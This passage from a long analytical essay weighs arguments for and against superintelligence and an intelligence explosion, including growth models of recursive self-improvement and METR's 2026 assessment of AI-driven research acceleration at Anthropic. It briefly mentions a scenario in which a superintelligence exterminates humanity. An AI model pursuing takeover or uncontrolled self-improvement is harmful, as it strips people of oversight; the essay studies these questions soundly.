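| Hours needed to prove a theorem | 10 | 3 | 5 |

Errors, engines and hours have no common unit, but B beats A at all three tasks. We can combine the results by converting each into a score sᵢ that rises with performance, choosing a positive weight wᵢ for each task, and adding up the products wᵢsᵢ. Every term in B's total is larger than the matching term in A's, so B's total is higher whatever the weights. C translates better than B but does worse at the other two tasks, so which of them has the higher total depends on how much weight translation gets.

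Mathematicians call a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order. Kelly's squirrel and dolphin may be one such unranked pair. Superintelligence requires ranking only one pair, the AI system and the best humans. Williams therefore describes it as an advantage "at virtually every cognitive task", without referring to an overall quantity.

The objection still partly applies to the words "virtually every". If an AI system loses to people at a few tasks, someone has to decide whether those few matter, and their number depends on how one divides up the work. Teaching a class of seven-year-olds could count as one task or as two hundred. While AI is far ahead of people at some things and behind at others, as agent C is with A, whether it has passed the human level depends on how someone weights the tasks. This is a good reason to distrust announcements that AI has reached "human level",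 but a later system could still beat people at almost every task.

Speed is another example that doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence. Bostrom's book describes a "speed superintelligence", which does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A mind running a thousand times faster than yours would do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

In his third counterclaim, Kelly argues that a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation only if one ignores time and memory. In practice, he says, the material strongly affects what runs fast enough to be useful, so thought very like ours would need tissue very like ours, and the cheapest way to get that is to have a baby. This argument is about imitating human thought, and a system can outperform people without imitating them. Kelly himself considers the strangeness of artificial minds their main advantage. Differences in speed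 between materials could also favour machines, since transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire a few hundred times at most.

### Superintelligence as a free lunch

Kelly's second counterclaim is that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything, like a Swiss army knife, will do each thing worse than a specialist. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel based his case against superintelligence on the same idea, also in 2017.

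Hoel compares a superintelligence to an organism that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to be tougher than a tardigrade, multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than orcas. One can define such a creature, but it could not exist, because the features that help in one environment are a burden in another. Hoel thinks the same holds for minds. Adapting a brain or a network to some problems makes it worse at others, so no single system could play perfect Go, bluff at poker, tell a funny story and also factor enormous numbers.

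The phrase comes from a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Let X be a finite set of possible solutions and Y a finite set of scores. A problem is a function f that assigns a score to each solution. A search algorithm tries solutions one at a time, never repeating one, and may use the scores it has already seen to choose the next. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any number of tries m, and any sequence d of m scores, the theorem states that

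Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where each sum runs over every possible function f from X to Y. If all problems are equally likely, then every algorithm has the same chance of seeing any given run of scores, and so the same average success.

When all functions are equally likely, learning is impossible, and a method that moves towards better scores does no better than one that moves towards worse ones. For example, if each of three closed boxes either holds a prize or is empty, there are eight equally likely arrangements. Whichever box an algorithm opens first, it finds a prize in four of them. Within those four, each of the other boxes is full in two and empty in two, and the same is true if the first box was empty. The algorithm therefore can't use what it has seen to decide where to look next.

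The problems people face have more regularity than most possible functions. There are 2²⁰ strings of 20 bits, a little over a million, so there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 ways to label every string "yes" or "no". A typical labelling is a patternless table that nobody could describe more briefly than by writing it out, and fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ labellings have a description of 1,000 bits or less. Tasks such as recognising a face or predicting an orbit have regularities that permit short descriptions, but such problems are so rare among all possible functions that they hardly affect the average.

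The theorem also applies to people. Averaged over all functions, a human engineer searches no better than a lizard. If that ruled out a system that outperforms people at the tasks people care about, it would also rule out people outperforming lizards at those tasks.

Hoel knows that the theorem counts all problems equally, so he relies instead on a looser principle, that gains in one place require losses elsewhere. This is true of a system that already makes the best possible use of its resources, but a less efficient system can improve at many things at once. There is no evidence that the human brain, which evolved to run on a few hundred calories a day, is anywhere near the best possible. More resources also relax the trade-off. A data centre can add a poker program without deleting its Go program, whereas the skull limits how large a brain can grow.

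Hoel's examples also use perfection as the standard, but superintelligence requires only a large advantage over people. His evidence included game-playing programs of the time, which did well at some video games and badly at others. He later acknowledged that single systems now do well at many tasks. He expects human-level AI within his lifetime, but still not the kind of superintelligence that Bostrom describes.

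### A formula for universal intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed the very thing that Kelly and Crane say cannot exist, a single number for the intelligence of any agent:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so each additional bit halves an environment's weight. Because simple, regular environments have most of the weight, an agent that learns from experience can score better than one that doesn't, and the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply.

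One weakness of the formula is that its ranking of agents can depend on the language the environments' programs are written in. Suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, which gives weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent P earns 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, for a weighted total of 0.525. Agent Q earns 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, for a total of 0.55, so Q ranks as more intelligent. In another language, the second environment might take 3 bits, which changes the weights to 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8. P then scores 0.5 and Q 0.45, so P ranks higher.

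The full version has the same problem. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that the choice of language can change the scores drastically, and called the measure "entirely subjective". Nobody can calculate the measure exactly either, because no algorithm computes K for every environment.

Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. For any agent, however foolish, one can construct an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. Agent B can therefore outperform agent A in this way only within a limited set of tasks. For superintelligence, the relevant set is the mental tasks that people perform or would like performed, which is much smaller than the set of all computable environments and much easier to justify.

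The formula also limits how high any agent can score. With programs coded in the standard way, the weights add up to no more than 1, and no reward exceeds 1, so no agent can score above 1. Intelligence can therefore be a single quantity and still have a limit. Hoel objects that even Einstein would score low on this measure, because people are bad at most of the problems it includes. If he is right, people are far below the limit.

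### Body, environment and culture

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that a brain is only one part of what makes someone intelligent, alongside a body, an environment and a culture. A newborn human brain placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea would probably not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company never acquire most human abilities. In his view, human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, as an octopus's is in being an octopus.

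Chollet also argues from IQ that if the brain were the main limit on achievement, people with the very highest scores would be solving problems that no one else can. Most of them lead fairly ordinary lives, while the physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, which is high but not rare. Chollet concludes that circumstances limit what an individual brain can do, and that most of our ability is stored outside it, in language, books, tools and institutions. He doubts an intelligence explosion because, on this view, improving one artificial brain would soon stop producing gains.

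Brains need culture, but some brains get far more out of the same culture than others. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in an infant chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her with their son for nine months. Gua learned to obey spoken requests but never learned to speak. The evidence from IQ is weak for a related reason. Human brains are all nearly the same size and design, so we can infer little from differences in achievement between people about a system that differs from people at least as much as people differ from chimpanzees.

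The isolated artificial brain is also a poor description of AI developers' products. Developers train language models on much of the culture that Chollet says a brain needs, connect them to the software and databases that people use, and can run thousands of copies that work together. But these systems lack bodies, laboratories and legal authority, and in these respects what they can achieve still depends on what people let them use.

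Chollet still allows comparisons between minds. In 2019 he proposed a measure that rates a system by how efficiently it learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets.

### Pinker and Alexander

These arguments reached a wider public in autumn 2026. On 20 September the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the "AI 2027" scenario in which a superintelligence exterminates humanity, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined because he considered audience votes a poor way to find the truth, and made his case in writing. He first argued that the doom scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power that can be extrapolated from animals to dull people, to clever people and on to an omniscient machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems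 and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He had already described intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets" in *Enlightenment Now* (2018).

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his argument does not depend on a theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass people. He complained that Pinker had been doubting the next improvement since 2019, and pointed out that an unreleased OpenAI model had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

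The comparison between GPT-6 and GPT-3 is sound, and Pinker's point about mechanisms does not undermine it. The newer model beats the older one at practically every task, as agent B beats agent A. The forecast needs more support, because a quantity can rise at every step and never reach a given level. For example, the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on never reaches 1. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but claims that nobody has a good argument that this will happen at or just below the human level.

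Kelly had asked, conversely, what evidence there is that people are not already at the maximum. Games provide some, since chess and Go programs passed the best human players and went on improving for years. But any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against one. Limits exist, but they vary from task to task, and people have reached them mainly on easy tasks. No one knows how much better than the best humans a system could be at open-ended work such as political strategy, and Alexander's point about missing arguments counts equally against anyone who is sure it could be vastly better.

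### The g factor in people, animals and machines

Alexander's second reply concerns the *g* factor. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, *g*, accounts for roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people's scores on a varied set of tests. Alexander says that psychologists have found something similar in rats, primates and birds, and that there is a general factor of cognition across animal species.

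The primate study by Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) supports him. They collected published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and the extraction of hidden food in 62 primate species. After adjusting for how much each species had been studied, they found that species with more reports of one behaviour tended to have more of the other four. The measure depends on what observers happened to report, but it also correlated with how well the species learned in captivity.

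In the study Alexander cites, Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave 36 species of birds and mammals two tests of self-control, one of which required the animal to reach food by going round to the open end of a transparent tube. Species with larger brains did better. These results cannot support his conclusion that different abilities rise together, because both tests measured self-control.

Evidence for a general factor of intelligence among individuals of the same species is mixed. Louis Matzel and colleagues (2003) put 56 mice through five learning tasks and found a factor that accounted for 38 per cent of the variation. But Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues (2020) pooled 555 correlations between cognitive abilities in animals and found an average of only 0.185, which they considered weak support for general intelligence.

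Pinker had answered the point about *g* four years before, in the exchange that Aaronson (2022) published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. He compared *g* to horsepower, a meaningful measurement that does not explain how a car moves. The writer Richard Hanania, who had argued that additional intelligence yields diminishing returns, also raised *g* with him in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. The comparison is apt, but it helps Alexander at least as much as Pinker, because one can tell that one engine is more powerful than another without knowing how either works, and engineers have raised horsepower enormously since the first cars.

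A correlation between abilities in people need not hold in machines. Good sprinters also tend to be good jumpers, but a racing car cannot jump. Alexander's last argument draws on better evidence, the AI models themselves. From GPT-2 to GPT-6, the models that translate best have also written the best sonnets and made the best political forecasts, often without special training for these skills. Each generation had more computing power and data than the one before, which would improve many abilities together whether or not they share a mechanism. This broad improvement is enough for a forecast of superintelligence, which doesn't depend on what causes the improvement.

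### What thinking cannot replace

On 23 November Pinker published a much longer answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), in which he kept his view of intelligence. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the novelist's voice, awards him the point for regarding intelligence as a mechanism rather than an elixir, and answers Alexander's phrase "significantly smarter than humans" with the question "Smarter at what?" Alexander's forecast already implies the answer "nearly everything."

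Kelly had already made Pinker's stronger point, about observation and experiment, in his fifth counterclaim. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. No one can work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about every existing paper, because those papers don't contain the necessary data. Experiments on living things can go no faster than the organisms' own biological processes, and physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations help pick out promising ideas, but they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, so researchers have to test the results in the real world.

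This rules out omniscience, which superintelligence does not require, but leaves open how much more a better mind could learn from the same data. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins with an accuracy that biologists had failed to reach for fifty years. It learned to do so from structures that they had already determined in the laboratory and published. It could not have succeeded without those decades of experiments, but the experimenters had not been able to make equally accurate predictions from the same results.

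## Arguments that AI cannot improve itself explosively

Critics of the intelligence explosion can accept that machines may one day far outperform people at almost everything, but they doubt that machines will get there by building better versions of themselves ever faster. Experiments take time in AI research, as they do in biology, which is a problem for premise 4, that AI will speed up AI research.

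### Whether the loop can start

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi doubts that recursive self-improvement can happen at all. A computer only carries out operations, so a program could make itself more intelligent only by carrying out a particular sequence of operations that had that effect. Nobody can specify those operations, so there is little reason to believe that a machine could perform them.

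The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that this argument would also rule out things that plainly exist, such as good machine translation. Nobody can write down the operations that turn any English sentence into good Swedish, yet language models translate well because they learned operations that work during training. An AI system could look for better AI in the same way, by trying a change, testing the result and keeping what works.

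Such a search needs a reliable test of whether a change is an improvement. It is easy to check that a new method trains a model in half the time, but much harder to check that a model chooses better research questions than before. Hattiangadi's argument therefore fails as a proof of impossibility, but it raises the question of how far a machine can improve abilities that nobody knows how to score.

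### Thorstad's five reasons

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. It disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. The singularity hypothesis requires AI to improve at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, and most kinds of growth are too slow for that. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

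Defenders therefore usually assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with world population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model projected an infinite population in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and its growth has been slowing for decades.

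Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

1. An extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, a demand that Williams's responsible skeptics also make. A few suggestive considerations are not enough.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. Artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from whoever is solving them.
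3. One bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation became instantaneous and the rest stayed as slow as before, the whole would run only ten times faster.
4. Physical limits stop rapid growth. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly risks overheating, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the resources that go into it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

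The demand for extraordinary evidence is reasonable, but it only determines who has the burden of proof. Physical limits guarantee that growth will end, but we can't tell from them how high it can go first. A company that cannot shrink its transistors any further can still buy more chips or find a more efficient algorithm.

To support the fifth reason, Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Chess uses the Elo system, in which a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent is expected to score ten times as much. Someone who gains 400 rating points every few years is improving linearly in rating but exponentially in the odds of winning. Thorstad's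 opponents have the same problem when they describe machines "orders of magnitude" more intelligent than people, since intelligence has no agreed unit. For recursive self-improvement, the most useful measure is how much research a system can do.

### The evidence that ideas get harder to find

The main evidence for Thorstad's second reason is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. They measured research productivity, the rate of progress divided by the research effort behind it. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining that pace took 18 times as much research effort at the end as at the start. Across the United States economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years.

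Thorstad adds figures from two other fields. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. The drug figures partly reflect stricter safety rules, but such rules cannot explain what happened in chips. Chollet also used this pattern to argue against the intelligence explosion in his 2017 essay, pointing out that science advances at a roughly steady pace although the number of scientists has grown enormously.

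Moore's law continued despite falling research productivity because the industry kept hiring more researchers. Progress depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty. Human research effort grows slowly because people take decades to raise and train. If AI did the research, effort would grow as the technology improved.

### A model of the loop

A simple equation shows what follows. Let A be the capability of the best AI systems and g the rate at which it grows, as a proportion per year:

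g = k · R^a · A^(−b)

Here R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent a measures the returns to effort. At a = 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate, and a is lower if researchers get in one another's way or duplicate work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At b = 1, doubling capability halves the growth rate that a given amount of effort produces.

As long as people supply the effort, R does not depend on A, and growth slows unless companies keep adding researchers. Now suppose that AI supplies the effort, so that R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate then varies as A^(a−b), and each doubling of capability takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. If b = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are:

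| | a = 1.2 | a = 1 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 6.5 years |
| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 30 years |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in all three columns, yet growth speeds up in one and slows down in another. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not rule out an explosion, and the critic has to show that b is larger than a.

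For growth to stay constant, as it did under Moore's law, R^a has to rise as fast as A^b. In Bloom's figures for chips, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. So b was only about a fifth of a, and progress would have accelerated sharply if research effort had risen in step with the number of transistors. For the whole US economy, however, Bloom and his colleagues estimate that b is about three times a, which would make the loop fade. Both sets of figures show ideas getting harder to find, but they lead to opposite forecasts.

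AI capability might resemble either one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists, two of them at METR, examines a series of such models to determine whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. METR (2026) introduced the paper in a research note in July.

### Thorstad's objections to Chalmers and Bostrom

Defenders of an intelligence explosion need a reason to think that a is at least as large as b. Chalmers offered one in 2010 when he proposed that skill at designing intelligent systems always rises in proportion to the designer's intelligence. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. He considered the difference in their ability fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

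Thorstad objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also objects that intelligence is not the same as skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Both objections are sound, but they show only that Chalmers's claim is unsupported, not that it is false.

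Bostrom models the rate at which intelligence grows as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. In this model, an explosion occurs if optimisation power rises while recalcitrance stays low.

Bostrom gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that AI systems would be easy to improve. Thorstad considers three of them plausible but too weak. Engineers might quickly simplify a software copy of a human brain, give a system more knowledge, such as the entire Library of Congress, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad expects some fast gains from these steps but sees no reason for the gains to continue. He thinks the other two reasons, a single brilliant software insight and a shift to general reasoning that the system can apply to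 its own design, merely restate the hope that an intelligence explosion will happen.

His dismissal of knowledge and hardware has held up less well than the rest of his argument. He remarks that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it "has only taken us so far". But much of the progress in language models came from training on huge collections of text with more and more computing power. That progress was very fast by the standards of most technologies, but it required steeply rising investment from companies and was not an explosion.

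Bostrom and Thorstad disagree most sharply about Moore's law. Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with the historical record for hardware and software. If so, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. When the system takes over its own improvement, growth becomes hyperbolic, which corresponds to a − b = 1 in the equation above. Thorstad replies that effort rose 18-fold and that intelligence did not grow in step with hardware.

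Thorstad is right about both facts, but the 18-fold rise weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit of improvement, whereas Bloom's figure is for effort per doubling. Over those 43 years the effort per doubling rose 18-fold, but the last doubling added about three million times as many transistors as the first, so the effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. Thorstad's conclusion that recalcitrance rose therefore depends almost entirely on his other claim, that intelligence lags far behind hardware, and that claim depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

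### Scarce computing power

In the model AI supplies all the research effort, but AI researchers also need computers on which to test their ideas. A thousand times as many researchers would achieve little if they had to share the same machines. Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. If L is research labour and C is computing power for experiments, and both count equally, then

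R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). Suppose that L and C both start at 1, and that labour rises a thousandfold while computing power stays fixed. At an elasticity of 2, research effort rises about 266-fold. At an elasticity of 1, where the formula becomes R = √(L·C), it rises 32-fold. At 0.5 it does not quite double.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour substitutes well for computing power in their basic model, but hardly at all in a second model that accounts for the growing size of experiments on the best systems. Data from four companies over ten years are too limited to decide between the two models.

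Even the middle case, an elasticity of 1, can stop an explosion. With fixed computing power, R then rises only as the square root of A, which halves the effective value of a. An a of 1.2 becomes 0.6, and the ten doublings take about 47 years instead of 5.8. The real effect should be milder, because companies keep buying chips and better AI might learn more from each experiment or get by with smaller ones.

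### Tasks that remain human, and losses in the loop

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies to people too. Suppose that AI speeds up most of a researcher's work by a factor s but leaves a fraction f of it untouched. The whole job then gets faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If humans must still do a tenth of the work in AI research, AI can speed up that research at most tenfold, however good it becomes. If the human share shrinks to a hundredth, the limit rises to a hundredfold. Human tasks therefore prevent an explosion only if AI fails to take them over, and the tasks most likely to stay human are those with no clear test of success.

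The AI researcher Nathan Lambert combines several of these limits in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He accepts that AI models are becoming central to building AI, but expects friction to prevent the gains from compounding as recursive self-improvement requires. Automated research works best on narrow targets that a computer can score, while building a leading model means trading off many goals. Each additional agent working in parallel also contributes less than the one before, and people inside companies still decide who gets the scarce computing power. He had also emphasized human factors in an earlier Interconnects piece, *State of play of AI progress*, arguing that fierce competition between companies was probably the main driver of progress in 2025.

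The growth model shows how much friction would stop growth from accelerating. Suppose that when capability doubles, useful research effort less than doubles because some of the gain is lost to friction. With a = 1.2 and b = 1, losing one-sixth of the exponent lowers the effective a to 1, and growth stops accelerating. A larger loss makes growth slow down. If a were 3, growth could still accelerate after a loss of more than half the exponent. Lambert's argument is therefore strong if a is only a little above b, but he has no measurement of the gap.

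### Why the loop cannot become infinitely fast

With a = 1.2, the model reaches infinite capability after 7.7 years. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that to reach infinite capability in finite time, the system has to go round the loop infinitely many times, so the time for each round has to approach zero. If every round takes at least some fixed amount of time and improves the system by at most some fixed factor, capability can grow no faster than exponentially.

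Each round of AI research requires training a new system, testing it and putting it to use. These steps are hard to shorten indefinitely, and a large training run takes weeks or months. In the mathematical model, the nineteenth doubling would take less than a month and the fifty-first about nine hours. Long before the fifty-first, a new system would have to start work before its predecessor had finished training it.

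Ord's point rules out a mathematical singularity, but it allows growth that most people would call explosive. If each round took a month and doubled capability, capability would increase 4,096-fold in a year, which might be enough for the singularity hypothesis. To rule out such rapid growth, a critic needs to show with measurements that rounds take much longer than a month or bring much smaller gains.

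### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, which also measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, made the most direct attempt to measure this at Anthropic in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

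Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
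|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise the team |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The interval in the main analysis covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the wider range comes from changing an assumption about how difficulty is spread across the tasks, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. According to METR, the lower figure of 1.4 could be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or to its models being less finely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. An unusually slow period before October 2025 could also make the later speed-up look bigger than it was.

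METR attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, to AI, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher it interviewed named hiring as the biggest factor. Another said that colleagues used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, but now ran many more of them because AI set them up.

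Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding goes against Thorstad and Lambert on bottlenecks, at least in the short run. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public cannot check it because Anthropic removed the analysis behind it.

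### How far to trust redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, and agreed with many of the conclusions.

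Anthropic had other interests in the result. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors might welcome news of faster progress. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who declined, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

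METR nevertheless disagreed with the company. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. In the confidential version of that report, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and objected that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

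Anyone can assess the range of 1.1 to 2.9 as evidence, and it makes some acceleration likely. Accepting the 80 per cent share and the absence of bottlenecks depends mainly on trusting METR. A skeptic can reasonably give those two findings less weight, but has no comparable evidence against them.

### What a doubling of the pace implies

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has four steps:

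1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and their elasticity of substitution is 1, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or about 4 to 9 times.
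3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the requirement keeps growing.
4. The speed-up of researchers by autumn 2026 was therefore perhaps 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Staff voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Counts of code are not much better evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, whose argument appears in METR's *Notes*, derives a speed-up of more than 2 times from the same figure.

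If Cotra's figure of 10 is right, the formula for untouched tasks implies that the work AI does not speed up took at most a tenth of researchers' time to begin with. The figure would also mean that a shortage of computing power for experiments has slowed the researchers' gains without cancelling them. But Cotra assumed an elasticity of 1 to reach that figure, so it is not evidence about the elasticity.

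Cotra and Mowshowitz both note that a naive extrapolation of the acceleration leads to superintelligence, or to fully automated AI research, in about a year. In the growth model, one doubling of the pace is not enough to support this extrapolation, because R jumps and growth speeds up as soon as AI begins to supply research effort, whether a or b is larger. Only the growth after that jump differs between the two cases. With b = 1, each further doubling of capability raises the growth rate by 15 per cent if a = 1.2 and lowers it by 19 per cent if a = 0.7. METR's estimate of the pace has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which is much too wide to reveal a change of that size. Telling the two cases apart would take several more years of data at the old pace, or perhaps one or two at the new one.

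The assessment does count against skeptics who expected AI to contribute little to AI research. Mowshowitz recalls that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt, who expects AI to become very powerful, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Adding scores from Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the AECI estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump. Even so, AI could progress faster in the laboratory and still spread slowly outside it.

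### Papers that AI agents write alone

All these measurements concern people working with AI, but in the growth model AI eventually does the research by itself. The evidence on AI working alone is much less favourable to an explosion. In trials that the CRUX project reported in July 2026, AI agents wrote research papers and expert reviewers rejected them. Writing a good paper is an open-ended task in which the author has to find a question worth asking, notice misleading results and judge what the evidence supports. No automatic test can score most of this.

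The rejections show that the agents could not yet do a researcher's whole job to an expert's satisfaction, but not how far short they fell, because leading AI conferences also reject about three-quarters of the papers people submit. A fair comparison would need human papers on similar questions, written with similar resources, and reviewers who did not know which papers the agents wrote. Also, a paper published in July tested models from earlier in the year, and Anthropic's internal models had advanced by October.

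The CRUX and METR findings are compatible. METR itself found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". An AI that writes poor papers can still double a laboratory's pace by setting up experiments, writing code and monitoring training runs while people choose the questions. But if people have to keep choosing the questions, their share of the work limits the speed-up, and Anthropic may already be approaching that limit. An explosion requires AI to choose the questions too, so repeating CRUX-style trials with newer models and a human comparison group would test that ability more directly than higher benchmark scores would.

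## Arguments that current methods will stall, and how such predictions have fared

AI can speed up AI research only as long as the underlying method keeps producing better systems. Nearly all the leading systems are large language models. Developers train a neural network to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task. Several prominent critics think this method lacks something essential and will stop improving before it reaches the human level. Some of them named tasks that the models would fail, so their predictions can be checked.

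### Marcus on reasoning

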